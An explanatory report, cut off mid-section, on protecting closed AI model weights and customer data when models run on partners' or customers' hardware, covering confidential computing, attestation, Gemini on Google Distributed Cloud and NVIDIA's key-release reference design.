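# Running closed frontier AI models on hardware the developer does not control

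## Why closed models leave their developers' machines, and what confidential computing promises

A closed AI model is one whose developer sells access but keeps the weights secret. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even a few trillion. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed models. The simplest way for a developer to keep weights secret is to run the model only on its own machines and let customers reach it over the internet. Developers now also place weights on machines that others hold, in the data centres of partners such as the big cloud companies and sometimes in a customer's own building.

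Confidential computing is the main technical safeguard for weights on hardware the developer does not control. It uses hardware features to shield code and data from the machine's operator while they are in use. A closed model's weights stay encrypted until a statement signed by the machine's chip shows which software the machine is running. But the developer may want to hide the weights from the same party that holds the machine, and that party can open the case.

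### What a copied file gives away

Weights are stored in ordinary files. To answer a request, a program multiplies the input by the weights, layer by layer, in an order defined by the model's architecture. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a design in which this program is generic and contains nothing the developer needs to protect. Since the program need not be secret, anyone who has the weights and a description of the architecture has the model.

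A copy of the model works as well as the original and runs without any contact with the developer. Whoever holds the copy can also retrain it, for instance to remove the refusals the developer trained into it. A developer can cancel a leaked password or close a customer's account, but it cannot disable a copy on someone else's disk.

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights only while they are stored or being transferred. The machine that runs the model must at some point hold them in readable form, because homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting them, is still too immature for models of this size, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) notes that on an unprotected server, the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, another tenant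 with enough privileges, or a person with physical access can read the weights.

The leak of a model from the French developer Mistral required no such sophistication. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a link appeared the same day on the message board 4chan. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. In most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

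Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's and wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's openly available Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised, meaning that someone had shortened its numbers so that it would run on smaller machines.

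Mensch made light of the leak, with some reason, since Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", as Mensch put it, and better ones were on the way. But a more important model would have spread in the same way. Within days another user had produced an unquantised version, and a researcher quoted by VentureBeat was looking forward to fine-tuned ones. Mensch did not demand that the poster take the files down, and instead left a comment suggesting attribution. A watermark may help a developer trace a copy to the customer who received it, but it does not stop the copy from running. One employee of the customer was able to leak the model, whatever the customer had agreed with Mistral.

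### Why customers want the model on their own site

Customers have a similar worry to the developer's. When they send prompts to a developer's machine, they hand over whatever the prompts contain and must rely on the developer's promises about what happens to that data. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* described large firms that, by September 2026, no longer found those promises sufficient. Their concerns began in June, when Anthropic changed the terms for its Fable model so that it could keep usage logs for 30 days to guard against complex and novel attacks.

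The details come from Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026). NVIDIA confined Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its own products. (*英伟达、Palantir等据报限制使用OpenAI和Anthropic最先进AI模型*, a brief from the Chinese outlet TMTPost, says Anthropic agreed, but Reuters does not report an agreement.) OpenAI faced similar suspicion over claims that it might have trained on user data to help solve a mathematical problem. Both developers say they do not train on customers' data by default, though they do collect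 anonymised metadata.

These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and they are evidence of fear rather than of misuse. Two of the firms also have a commercial interest in these concerns. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Palantir began offering US government agencies NVIDIA's Nemotron models for air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. The agencies run the models on their own infrastructure, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. The fear is still reasonable, because Anthropic's change in June showed that a supplier can alter its retention policy after a customer has come to depend on the model. If the model runs where no logs reach the developer, the customer no longer needs to trust that policy.

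Military and nuclear laboratories are not allowed to send classified data to a commercial service, and banks and hospitals have to satisfy regulators. NVIDIA adds that firms with a high volume of requests want predictable costs instead of a metered bill. Mensch argues that closed suppliers gain "immense leverage" over the businesses that use them, although The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* points out that this argument favors Mistral's own products.

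All these customers could instead run a model with openly published weights, which puts pressure on closed developers. According to NVIDIA, a service on the developer's machines protects the developer's property, open weights on the customer's machines protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. NVIDIA sells the hardware for confidential computing, so its claim needs testing. But a developer might still take the risk, because keeping its model in its own data centres would leave the customers most protective of their data to open-weight competitors.

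Developers also offer their models on partners' clouds because this makes the models easier for enterprises to buy. Many enterprises cannot easily buy from a new software supplier, which has to go through procurement and a risk assessment, but they already have contracts with a cloud company. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that when Mistral put its Large model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, it gained about 1,000 customers almost at once.

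### Three arrangements

The host, which physically holds the machine, and the operator, which administers it, can be different parties. The operator manages the infrastructure software, including firmware updates, the system that launches virtual machines, the network and the monitoring. Legal ownership of the hardware is separate from both roles and has less bearing than either on who can copy what.

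| Arrangement | Host | Operator | Owner of the hardware | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partner's cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Amazon Bedrock, Azure AI services |
| A partner's managed machine in the customer's building | Customer | Partner | Partner or customer, depending on the contract | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud |
| A machine the customer holds and runs | Customer | Customer, or a contractor it hires | Customer | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos |

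In a partner's cloud, the developer may rent virtual machines and build its own service on them, or the cloud company may offer the model through its own service, as Amazon does with Bedrock. Either way, the cloud company's software and staff manage the machines the model runs on. The customer's data still leave the building, so this arrangement does little for customers who object to that.

With a managed machine on the customer's premises, the customer's staff have physical access to the server and the partner's staff administer it, so neither group routinely has both kinds of access. Google's appliance for running Gemini is an example.

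When the customer both holds and runs the machine, neither the developer nor a partner has staff near the weights. One such customer is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which conducts nuclear weapons research for the US government. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's supercomputer. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), in a passage reproduced in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, recounts that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. By August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), the model o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, for researchers from three national laboratories. Nothing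 in the laboratory's announcement suggests that confidential computing shields the weights there. As far as the public accounts show, OpenAI relied on the laboratory's own security and good faith to protect the weights once they were on the machine.

OpenAI can perhaps manage that with a nuclear laboratory, but a developer with several hundred corporate customers would be back in Mistral's position with each of them.

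### From power-on to readable weights

Suppose a bank wants to run a closed model on a server in its own data centre. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the bank. The decryption key stays with a key broker, a service that releases it only to a machine that meets the developer's policy. The developer also specifies exactly which software versions may handle the weights.

When the bank turns on the server, the processor sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), a shielded area whose memory it encrypts with keys that never leave the chip. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer processor features, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can shield a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Ordinary programs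 run unchanged in this confidential virtual machine, and the bank's system software outside it cannot read its memory.

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic, so the weights have to be sent to them and the protection has to cover them too. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode for this purpose, with an encrypted link to the main processor. In the approach that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the GPU decrypts the weights only within its own private memory and switches off the debugging features that could reveal them.

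As the virtual machine starts, the hardware takes a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware, the operating system and the program that will run the model. Changing one byte of any of these changes the fingerprint. The chip then signs an attestation, a statement identifying the hardware and the measured software it has loaded. It signs with its secret attestation key, which the broker can trace to the chip's manufacturer through a chain of certificates. The GPU also supplies a signed report about itself.

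The virtual machine sends this evidence to the key broker, which checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved values. If an administrator at the bank had secretly added a program that writes the weights to a disk, a fingerprint would not match and the broker would not release the key.

The bank also controls the network, though, and could try to catch the key on its way in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic deal with this by having the virtual machine make a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and put the public one in the signed attestation. The broker uses it to encrypt the model key, and only the virtual machine, which holds the private one, can open the result. It then decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to answer requests. The release procedure in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* has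 seven steps and a separate service for judging the evidence, but the logic is the same. (A site with no outside connection cannot call a broker over the internet and needs a more elaborate protocol.)

The security of this chain depends mostly on the attestation key and the broker's location. Anyone who extracted the attestation key could sign a false statement describing approved software on genuine hardware, and the broker would hand over the model key. The most convenient place for the broker is the key-management service of the cloud that runs the model, but the cloud company could then bypass the release policy, and so could a thief who took over the developer's administrator account there, with what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a simple policy edit. They conclude that the assurance fails whenever anyone other than the developer controls the broker and is restricted only by software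 rules.

Slowdown used to be a fair objection to confidential computing, but it is a weak one on current hardware. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in the field, ran the same models on the same eight-GPU server with the protection on and off. Confidential inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of throughput with well-configured software and 30 to 40 percent with poorly suited configurations. The larger loss came mainly from sending too many separate instructions to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer when the channel is encrypted. Bundling a whole step's instructions into one submission removes most of this delay. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

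### Two promises in one technology

When vendors say "confidential AI", they may be promising to hide the customer's data from the developer, or to hide the developer's weights from the customer and any partner in between. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent protections that each need their own design, so a system can provide either or both.

Model Vault Encrypted, a product of the Canadian developer Cohere, promises to protect the customer's data. Cohere's *Security Model* lists both Cohere and the cloud provider as parties the customer need not trust. The customer's software checks the attestation before it sends anything, then encrypts each prompt with a key that originates inside the TEE. In the bank example, the developer's broker checked the attestation because the system had to protect the weights. A system that protects both weights and data needs both checks, which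 Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls mutual attestation.

An attestation identifies the program but does not show whether it behaves well. If the developer wrote the program, the developer could have included a function that sends users' prompts back to it, and the fingerprint would still match. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the company's design does not protect against a malicious software image from the model's developer, or against an application that logs what users type. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose letting every party read the source code and making the build reproducible, so that each party can compile the program and confirm that it gets the same file. These checks take real work, and a customer who skips them has to trust the developer.

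Moving the machine into the customer's building makes the customer's data easier to protect and the model's weights harder to protect. The customer can monitor the server's network cable or unplug it, so the developer has little chance of obtaining the data. But the customer also has physical access to the machine that holds the weights. And if the developer can't see users' prompts, it loses the logs that Anthropic, for one, intended to use to catch attackers.

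### What the technology assumes about physical access

Vendors acknowledge in their documentation that confidential computing offers limited protection against physical attacks. NVIDIA tells those who deploy its design for confidential containers, a packaged form of the same technology, that confidential computing "considers most physical attacks out of scope" and that the servers should be in physically secure data centres. In its threat model for confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA excludes all physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through traces such as timing or power use. Cohere lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk.

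Encrypted memory stops the cruder attacks. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* includes the cold-boot attack in this group. In that attack, a thief restarts or chills a machine and reads what is left in its memory chips, but encryption leaves the thief with only scrambled data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are more cautious and list vulnerability to cold-boot attacks among the flaws that particular hardware might still have. A patient attacker also has better tools, such as a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records or alters the data passing between them.

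The host can also switch the machine off, and none of these designs is meant to prevent that. A shutdown loses the developer some revenue but does not reveal its secrets.

The term "physically secure" does not specify which attackers the hardware is secure against. In a partner's cloud, the guards work for a company that could lose a large business if a developer's weights went missing. In the bank's data centre, they work for the bank and will not stop its own engineers from taking a server off the rack for a weekend. Confidential computing is meant only to make attacks uneconomic or impractical, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium definition that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. Whether an attack is uneconomic depends on what it yields, and a frontier model's weights are worth far more to an attacker than most of what companies keep in a TEE.

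RAND, an American research institute, set a stricter standard in a 2024 report on securing model weights. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE itself must include protection against physical attack if the model is dangerous enough to interest the most capable states. In NVIDIA's documentation, that protection has to come from the security of the building, which the customer owns in two of the three arrangements.

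## Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) runs Google's cloud software in a customer's own building, and has been able to run Gemini there since 2025. It comes in an air-gapped version and a connected version that needs a permanent link to Google. In both versions, the customer's staff usually have physical access to the machine that holds the weights.

### From the announcement to a single server

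Google announced Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) on 9 April 2025. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025) promised a public preview from the third quarter, on servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs that customers could buy through Google or their usual suppliers. Shirodkar wrote that, until then, organisations that had to keep their data on site could use only open-source models, and most had to assemble the hardware and software themselves. The air-gapped version of GDC was already authorised for US government work classified Secret and Top Secret.

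Gemini became generally available on air-gapped GDC on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Early customers included three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) date the preview of the connected version to 3 September and warn that deploying a model might intermittently fail.

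Cirrascale (2026), a San Diego company that rents out AI servers, announced on 22 April 2026 that it would offer Gemini on GDC as part of its own service. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in an interview for VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the smallest installation is one Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, and that customers never share a server. He said a private installation on Google's own AI chips (TPUs) needs a "gigantic footprint". Cirrascale began with a preview and expected general availability in June or July.

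The connected version has moved more slowly. Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API*, last updated on 17 July 2026, still describes it as a preview. Customers in 15 countries may order it, but only for evaluation and testing, and they may not show its output to a third party.

Google is also placing Gemini with partners in Europe. Fraga's *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros* (2026) reports that on 17 November Google announced Gemini for Cloud Dedicated, one of its sovereign clouds for European customers. Google relies on S3NS, the defence company Thales and other partners for sovereign cloud in Europe, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud « souverain »* (2026).

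### Which Gemini, and whose machine

Driggers told VentureBeat that customers get "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing. That may be true of each model Google supplies, but Google does not supply every model in every version of the platform. At the August 2025 release, the platform offered the faster, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the connected version, Google Cloud lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, limited to about 128,000 tokens of text at a time, although Shirodkar had advertised a million.

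The newer models named in the 2026 announcements are all Flash models. In *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, Sambi (2026) announced a preview of the latest Flash models on Blackwell GPUs for connected customers and said that air-gapped customers already had them. Dell named Gemini 3 Flash, which has a context window of more than a million tokens, and planned to support it on its newer XE9780 server in the second half of the year. The newest weights on customers' premises are therefore probably not Google's most valuable.

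The division of work differs from one variant to the next:

| Variant | Source or owner of the hardware | Location | Care of the hardware | Care of the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDC air-gapped | Google supplies it | Customer's site | Google, a trusted partner or both | Google, a trusted partner or both |
| GDC connected | Customer buys it from Dell | Customer's site | Customer, with Dell's support | Google |
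| Cirrascale's service | Cirrascale or the customer | Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's site | Cirrascale | Cirrascale, using Google's software |

Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes the air-gapped form as a fully managed service. The connected form requires more of the customer, who must buy, deploy and maintain the server while Google manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists the exact parts, including the power cords, and the software will not run on any other hardware. A Google technician must install it on site. The customer must also have a support contract, under which Dell engineers come to the site the next business day if something breaks. Staff from the customer, Google and Dell may therefore handle the server, and only Google's staff have an interest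 in guarding the weights.

Cirrascale replaces some of these people with its own staff. It takes the server from Dell and installs GDC and Gemini on it, according to Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026). Both news reports say the server can be installed in the customer's building. Cirrascale's announcement and product page mostly describe machines in its own data centres, where the customer's staff would not routinely have physical access. The server's location matters more to the safety of the weights than who owns the server.

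VentureBeat also wrote that Cirrascale's offer, unlike GDC, places the model outside Google's infrastructure. But Cirrascale itself describes the product as Gemini on GDC, and connected GDC already puts the model on hardware that the customer owns. (Google has a different product with a similar name, a portable air-gapped appliance that two people can carry. Google Cloud lists translation and speech recognition among its services, but not Gemini.)

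### Inside a confidential GPU

An ordinary GPU lets the server's system software read and write its memory, because that software has to move data in and out. In confidential mode, the GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed and blocks the rest of the machine from accessing most of its memory. Useful data can then enter or leave only through an encrypted channel.

The other end of the channel is in the confidential virtual machine. The driver there, which is the program that controls the GPU, exchanges public values with the GPU, and each side uses these values to compute the same secret key. The server's system software relays the messages but cannot derive the key from them.

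The virtual machine then requests a separate attestation from the GPU. This report covers the GPU's firmware and settings, and the GPU signs it with a key certified by NVIDIA. The processor's attestation, backed by Intel or AMD, covers the virtual machine but not the GPU's internal state, so a key broker needs both reports before it can safely release the key that decrypts the weights.

The weights can now be transferred to the GPU. On Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory directly, because the processor shields that memory from attached devices as well as from the host. The driver therefore encrypts the data and puts it in a staging area in unprotected memory. The GPU fetches the data, checks that it has not been altered, and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Commands and results are encrypted and sent through the same channel.

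The GPU can read the weights once they are in its memory, which Hopper does not encrypt. Hopper relies instead on the closed access route and on NVIDIA's placement of the memory chips in the same package as the processor, with no socket where someone could insert an interposer. Dell writes that models and data stay encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". Read strictly, this covers the transfer to GPU memory but not storage there.

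A model spread over eight GPUs also passes data between them, over a fast direct connection called NVLink. NVIDIA's mode for eight Hopper GPUs leaves this traffic unencrypted. It assigns all eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine so no other tenant shares the connection, but this would not stop someone who could tap the wiring. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic in hardware. They also support a newer standard that lets the GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory over an encrypted link, without the staging area, if the main processor supports the standard too.

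The traffic between GPUs is mostly intermediate results, which are worth much less than the weights, but the change from Hopper to Blackwell still closes a gap that matters on a customer's premises. Google announced Gemini on GDC as a Blackwell product, yet the certified server for the connected version contains eight H200s, which are Hopper GPUs. Connected customers got Blackwell only with the April 2026 preview.

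NVIDIA has since released a third generation, Rubin, which extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs. It also offers a "confidential bare metal" mode for developers that want to run and verify a dedicated machine themselves, without giving the infrastructure provider access. NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use its Blackwell GPUs to protect another closed model on customers' premises.

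NVIDIA says that protected models run at up to 98 percent of their normal speed, but this is a best case, and NVIDIA does not specify the model or test set-up. Better evidence comes from Asad and Grunseid, who measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent on Blackwell with well-configured software. Hopper may lose more speed because everything entering or leaving the GPU has to pass through the staging area.

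The loss is small because the weights cross the encrypted channel once, when the model loads, and then stay in the GPU. After that, the channel carries little more than commands and the text of requests and answers. Loading takes longer, but that delay occurs only when a machine restarts. Customers may notice the effect of the GPUs themselves first. Driggers told Network World that Gemini does not perform as well on NVIDIA's GPUs as on Google's TPUs, though he considered its performance on the GPUs more than adequate.

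### Driggers's account against Google's documentation

Driggers told VentureBeat that the model exists only in volatile memory, not on any disk. "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone," he said. Network World published the same account two days later, but Driggers was its source too, so it adds no independent support.

Google's documentation for the connected version makes the claim hard to take literally. The certified server has six 15.36-terabyte drives to store data for the confidential virtual machines that run Gemini. Google does not say whether this data includes encrypted weights, but storing them there would avoid a long download after every restart. The server's eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, and a model that filled this memory would take about two and a half hours to download at 1 gigabit per second, the minimum line speed Google requires.

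Driggers's description of updates supports the same conclusion. For customers who can never connect the machine to an outside network, Cirrascale takes away the old server and wipes it, and "a new server will show up with a new version of the model". The new server has no power in transit, so its weights must travel on storage that keeps its contents without power, unless someone loads them on arrival.

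The weights are probably stored encrypted on the drives and become readable only in protected memory. If so, cutting the power destroys the readable copy but leaves the encrypted one, whose safety depends on who can obtain the key. The parts list for the connected version includes a Dell service that lets customers keep failed drives instead of returning them. This protects the customers' data, but it would also leave them with any encrypted weights on those drives.

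Google documents a different shutdown trigger from the one Driggers stressed. The connected server must regularly prove its state to Google through an exchange called a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it resumes. This limits how long a server can run without proving its state, but an attacker who disconnects it still has half an hour with the weights in memory. The documentation also doesn't specify which component carries out the shutdown. This matters because the customer might be able to tamper with software on the host, but would not be able to reach code inside the confidential virtual machine.

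An air-gapped machine cannot maintain such a heartbeat. Neither form of GDC fully matches the appliance Driggers described. The connected form runs on a server the customer owns, but it stops after half an hour offline. The air-gapped form works offline, but according to Sambi it runs on hardware that Google supplies, while Driggers said that Cirrascale or the customer owns the server. Both could be right if Google supplies the server and then sells it. A buyer should still ask which form is on offer, because the safeguards Google documents for the connected form cannot carry over unchanged to the air-gapped one.

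If anyone tampers with the machine by doing something "against confidential compute", Driggers said, it turns itself off, records a marker, and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Google's instructions for the connected version describe a milder response. When attestation fails, the customer contacts a Google representative, and the virtual machines can start again once the heartbeat returns. The instructions don't mention a marker or returning the server.

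Some of the required parts could support such a feature. The server includes a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that can record which software a machine has started. It also comes with Dell's Secured Component Verification, which checks that the delivered server contains the same parts as when it left the factory. But a marker helps only against attacks that the machine can detect. Driggers did not say whether it would respond to someone opening the case or only to altered software. A device that passively monitors memory traffic, as in the TEE.fail attack, might not trigger it in either case. VentureBeat's conclusion that even physical possession of the hardware gives no access to the model goes beyond what Driggers described.

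The two accounts differ less on updates. Driggers said that an appliance has to reconnect to Google only to load a new model and can do so over a private line. A connected server is always online, and Google's firewall instructions allow for model downloads at any time.

### What Google has published about the safeguards

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says that confidential virtual machines and remote attestation protect both the weights and the prompts while in use. NVIDIA's publicity had focused on the customer's data; Kumar, in *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum*, credited confidential computing with protecting user prompts and fine-tuning data. Driggers, however, told Network World that the model matters most to Google.

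According to the documentation for the connected version, the virtual machines use Intel's TDX, and Google checks them through Intel's certificate service. The customer has to open an account with that service and give Google the access codes, which are ordinary subscription codes, not the attestation key inside the chip. Google also asks for the data drives' identifiers, which let someone reset and erase a self-encrypting drive. Google does not explain this request, but it probably wants the identifiers so that it can take control of the drives' encryption.

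These pages do not specify where the key to the weights is stored or which checks a server must pass to receive it. They describe attestation of the Intel processor but not of the GPUs, although Dell says attestation covers both on its newer server. They include no list of approved software fingerprints and no source code, so customers have no published way to confirm what the sealed virtual machine does with their prompts.

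That last omission matters because the server exchanges data with Google. Its firewall must allow traffic to a "recitation check service". The name suggests that the service checks whether the model is reproducing existing text, which might require sending it some of the output. Google promises that customers can keep all their data on their premises, but the documentation does not say what this service receives. This is not a concern for air-gapped customers, because no data can leave their systems.

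Google has been more open elsewhere. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes how Google's cloud hosts part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple's devices. The two companies developed open-source host software for it that outsiders can check. Customers of Google's own cloud can choose Intel as an independent verifier and use published code to encrypt prompts on their way to a protected server. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a sealed set-up meant to protect both the model's weights and confidential benchmarks. Google therefore knows how to let each side check the other, and customers who run Gemini in their own buildings could reasonably ask for the same.

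### Flat prices and metering

Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) advertised Gemini on GDC with a single licence per server, "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". A developer that charges by the token needs a reliable count, which it must protect from tampering when the model runs on someone else's premises. A flat price removes the need for that count, so a customer gains nothing by falsifying it. The server's eight GPUs still limit how much text the customer can generate in a day.

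The connected version still tracks usage. According to Google Cloud, logging is always on, and the server sends counts of requests, users, and input and output tokens to Google's monitoring service. The listed measurements don't include prompt text. Google may not bill by these counts, but it can see how heavily each customer uses the model. Dell's newer version of the same post no longer mentions the flat licence or the absence of tracking.

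Cirrascale also offers a flat price per appliance, but customers can instead pay per seat or per token. Its management software already sets token allowances for different kinds of staff, so it can presumably count tokens. At an air-gapped site, someone would have to take the count off-site by hand, and Cirrascale would have to trust the software that produced it. Driggers described what customers pay Cirrascale but not what it pays Google, so the interview does not show whether Google depends on such a count.

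Flat pricing removes one obstacle to copying a model by distillation, in which a customer asks the model millions of questions and trains another model on the answers. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this, because the customer is supposed to receive the answers. A metered service would charge for every question and let the developer see the traffic, whereas with a flat licence on an air-gapped server, extra questions take only electricity and time, and Google has no live record of them.

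## Releasing the model key at a disconnected site: Nvidia's reference design and the Weight Custody Manifest

An air-gapped server cannot connect to the developer to get the key to the weights. Something on the site has to release the key instead, and the site belongs to the party the developer wants to keep away from the weights. Google has not published how it handles this for Gemini. NVIDIA has published a detailed design for running closed models on customers' machines, and OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, has proposed a standard under which permission to hold the key expires unless renewed.

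NVIDIA's design is a reference architecture, a template that server makers and software companies adapt. It was last updated on 1 June 2026. One edition uses ordinary virtual machines, and the other uses Kubernetes, a system for running packaged programs across many servers. NVIDIA promises in the *Introduction* that the developer "retains exclusive control" of its weights on a customer's premises. That control is easiest to achieve when the key stays with the developer, but this isn't possible at a disconnected site.

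### Who does what

The design divides the work among seven parties, four of which matter most for the weights. The developer prepares the software and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The platform operator runs the server. A confidential-computing vendor supplies the attestation software. A "key-release authority" keeps the list of approved fingerprints, configures the key store and applies the developer's policy.

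NVIDIA also lists what each party must not have. The operator gets no readable weights, no model keys and no decrypted memory. The developer gets no access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs. The vendor gets no production keys unless it has explicitly agreed to run the release service. The key-release authority does not normally administer the server, but keeping those two roles separate is hard at a closed site where one organisation employs everybody.

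### From signed image to released key

The developer first builds a guest image, the complete software for the confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* restricts the image to the program that runs the model, the attestation client, the GPU libraries and a few start-up and health-check functions, with remote login turned off. Every extra program could be another way to extract the weights, and NVIDIA makes the developer responsible for closing such routes.

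The developer then signs the image, encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. The encrypted weights can be included in the image, kept on the customer's storage or downloaded from a file server after start-up. Finally, the developer loads the keys and the policy into a key store on the customer's premises, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

The operator switches the GPUs to confidential mode and launches the image. Because the measurements include the drivers, even a routine driver update changes the fingerprint, and someone must record and approve the new value before the machine can receive the production key again. At a disconnected site, someone must bring in that approval along with the update.

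Next, a program called the verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The attestation client collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with measurements of the guest image, and ties it all to the nonce. The customer cannot replay a recording of an earlier successful attestation because it contains a different nonce. The GPU signs its evidence with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacturing and that software on the server cannot access.

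The verifier needs evidence from the processor as well as the GPU. If only the GPU is protected, the decrypted model key and weights pass briefly through ordinary server memory on their way to it, and an administrator can read them there. An outside user describes this gap in a feature request to NVIDIA, *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*.

The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the fingerprints of known-good firmware and software. It rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, a changed guest image, disabled security features, revoked certificates and a GPU in an unapproved state. The key broker, which is part of the key store in this design, confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result. It then sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel, and the model can load into protected memory.

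NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* has installers try to break this sequence using a harmless sample key. They alter the guest image, change the number of virtual processors, take a GPU out of confidential mode, let certificates expire and attempt a memory dump. None of these attempts is allowed to expose the key. If the key store fails, the model does not start, so NVIDIA accepts an outage to avoid a leak.

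### The limits NVIDIA states

NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels here too. It also excludes flaws in the program that runs the model. The customer can send that program any input, and a bug that let a crafted request read memory would expose the weights from inside the protected area while the attestation remained valid. The threat model also leaves out a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, a serious omission when that administrator works for the customer.

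The Kubernetes edition's *Limitations and Open Questions* page links to NVIDIA's list of limitations. NVIDIA requires every GPU in the server to be in confidential mode, and a job that uses several GPUs must have all of them in one virtual machine. The protected software cannot run inside another virtual machine, and GPUs cannot transfer data directly to each other over the server's PCI bus.

The accompanying security warnings matter more to a developer. Settings that Kubernetes passes to the program can be manipulated unless the developer seals them cryptographically, and storage attached from outside may be malicious. For example, if the developer's program read the location of its output folder from an unsealed setting, the customer could redirect the output without changing the approved program.

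The software is also still awkward to install. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version built with Fortanix, which sells key management and attestation software. The standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a common server operating system, lack host-side support for AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines, so anyone installing the software needs special builds or a newer release.

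NVIDIA's validation example uses a Dell server with eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, each with 96 gigabytes of memory. The configuration in *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives each virtual machine one GPU. At one byte per weight, 96 gigabytes can hold fewer than 100 billion weights, while the largest closed models have several times that. NVIDIA lists bigger systems as supported, including servers with H200 and B200 GPUs, but its example does not show the release procedure with a frontier-size model.

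### A key store in the customer's building

NVIDIA says in its *Conclusion* that the developer controls the keys, but its procedure puts them in a key store on the customer's premises. Both can be true only if the customer can host the store without being able to control it.

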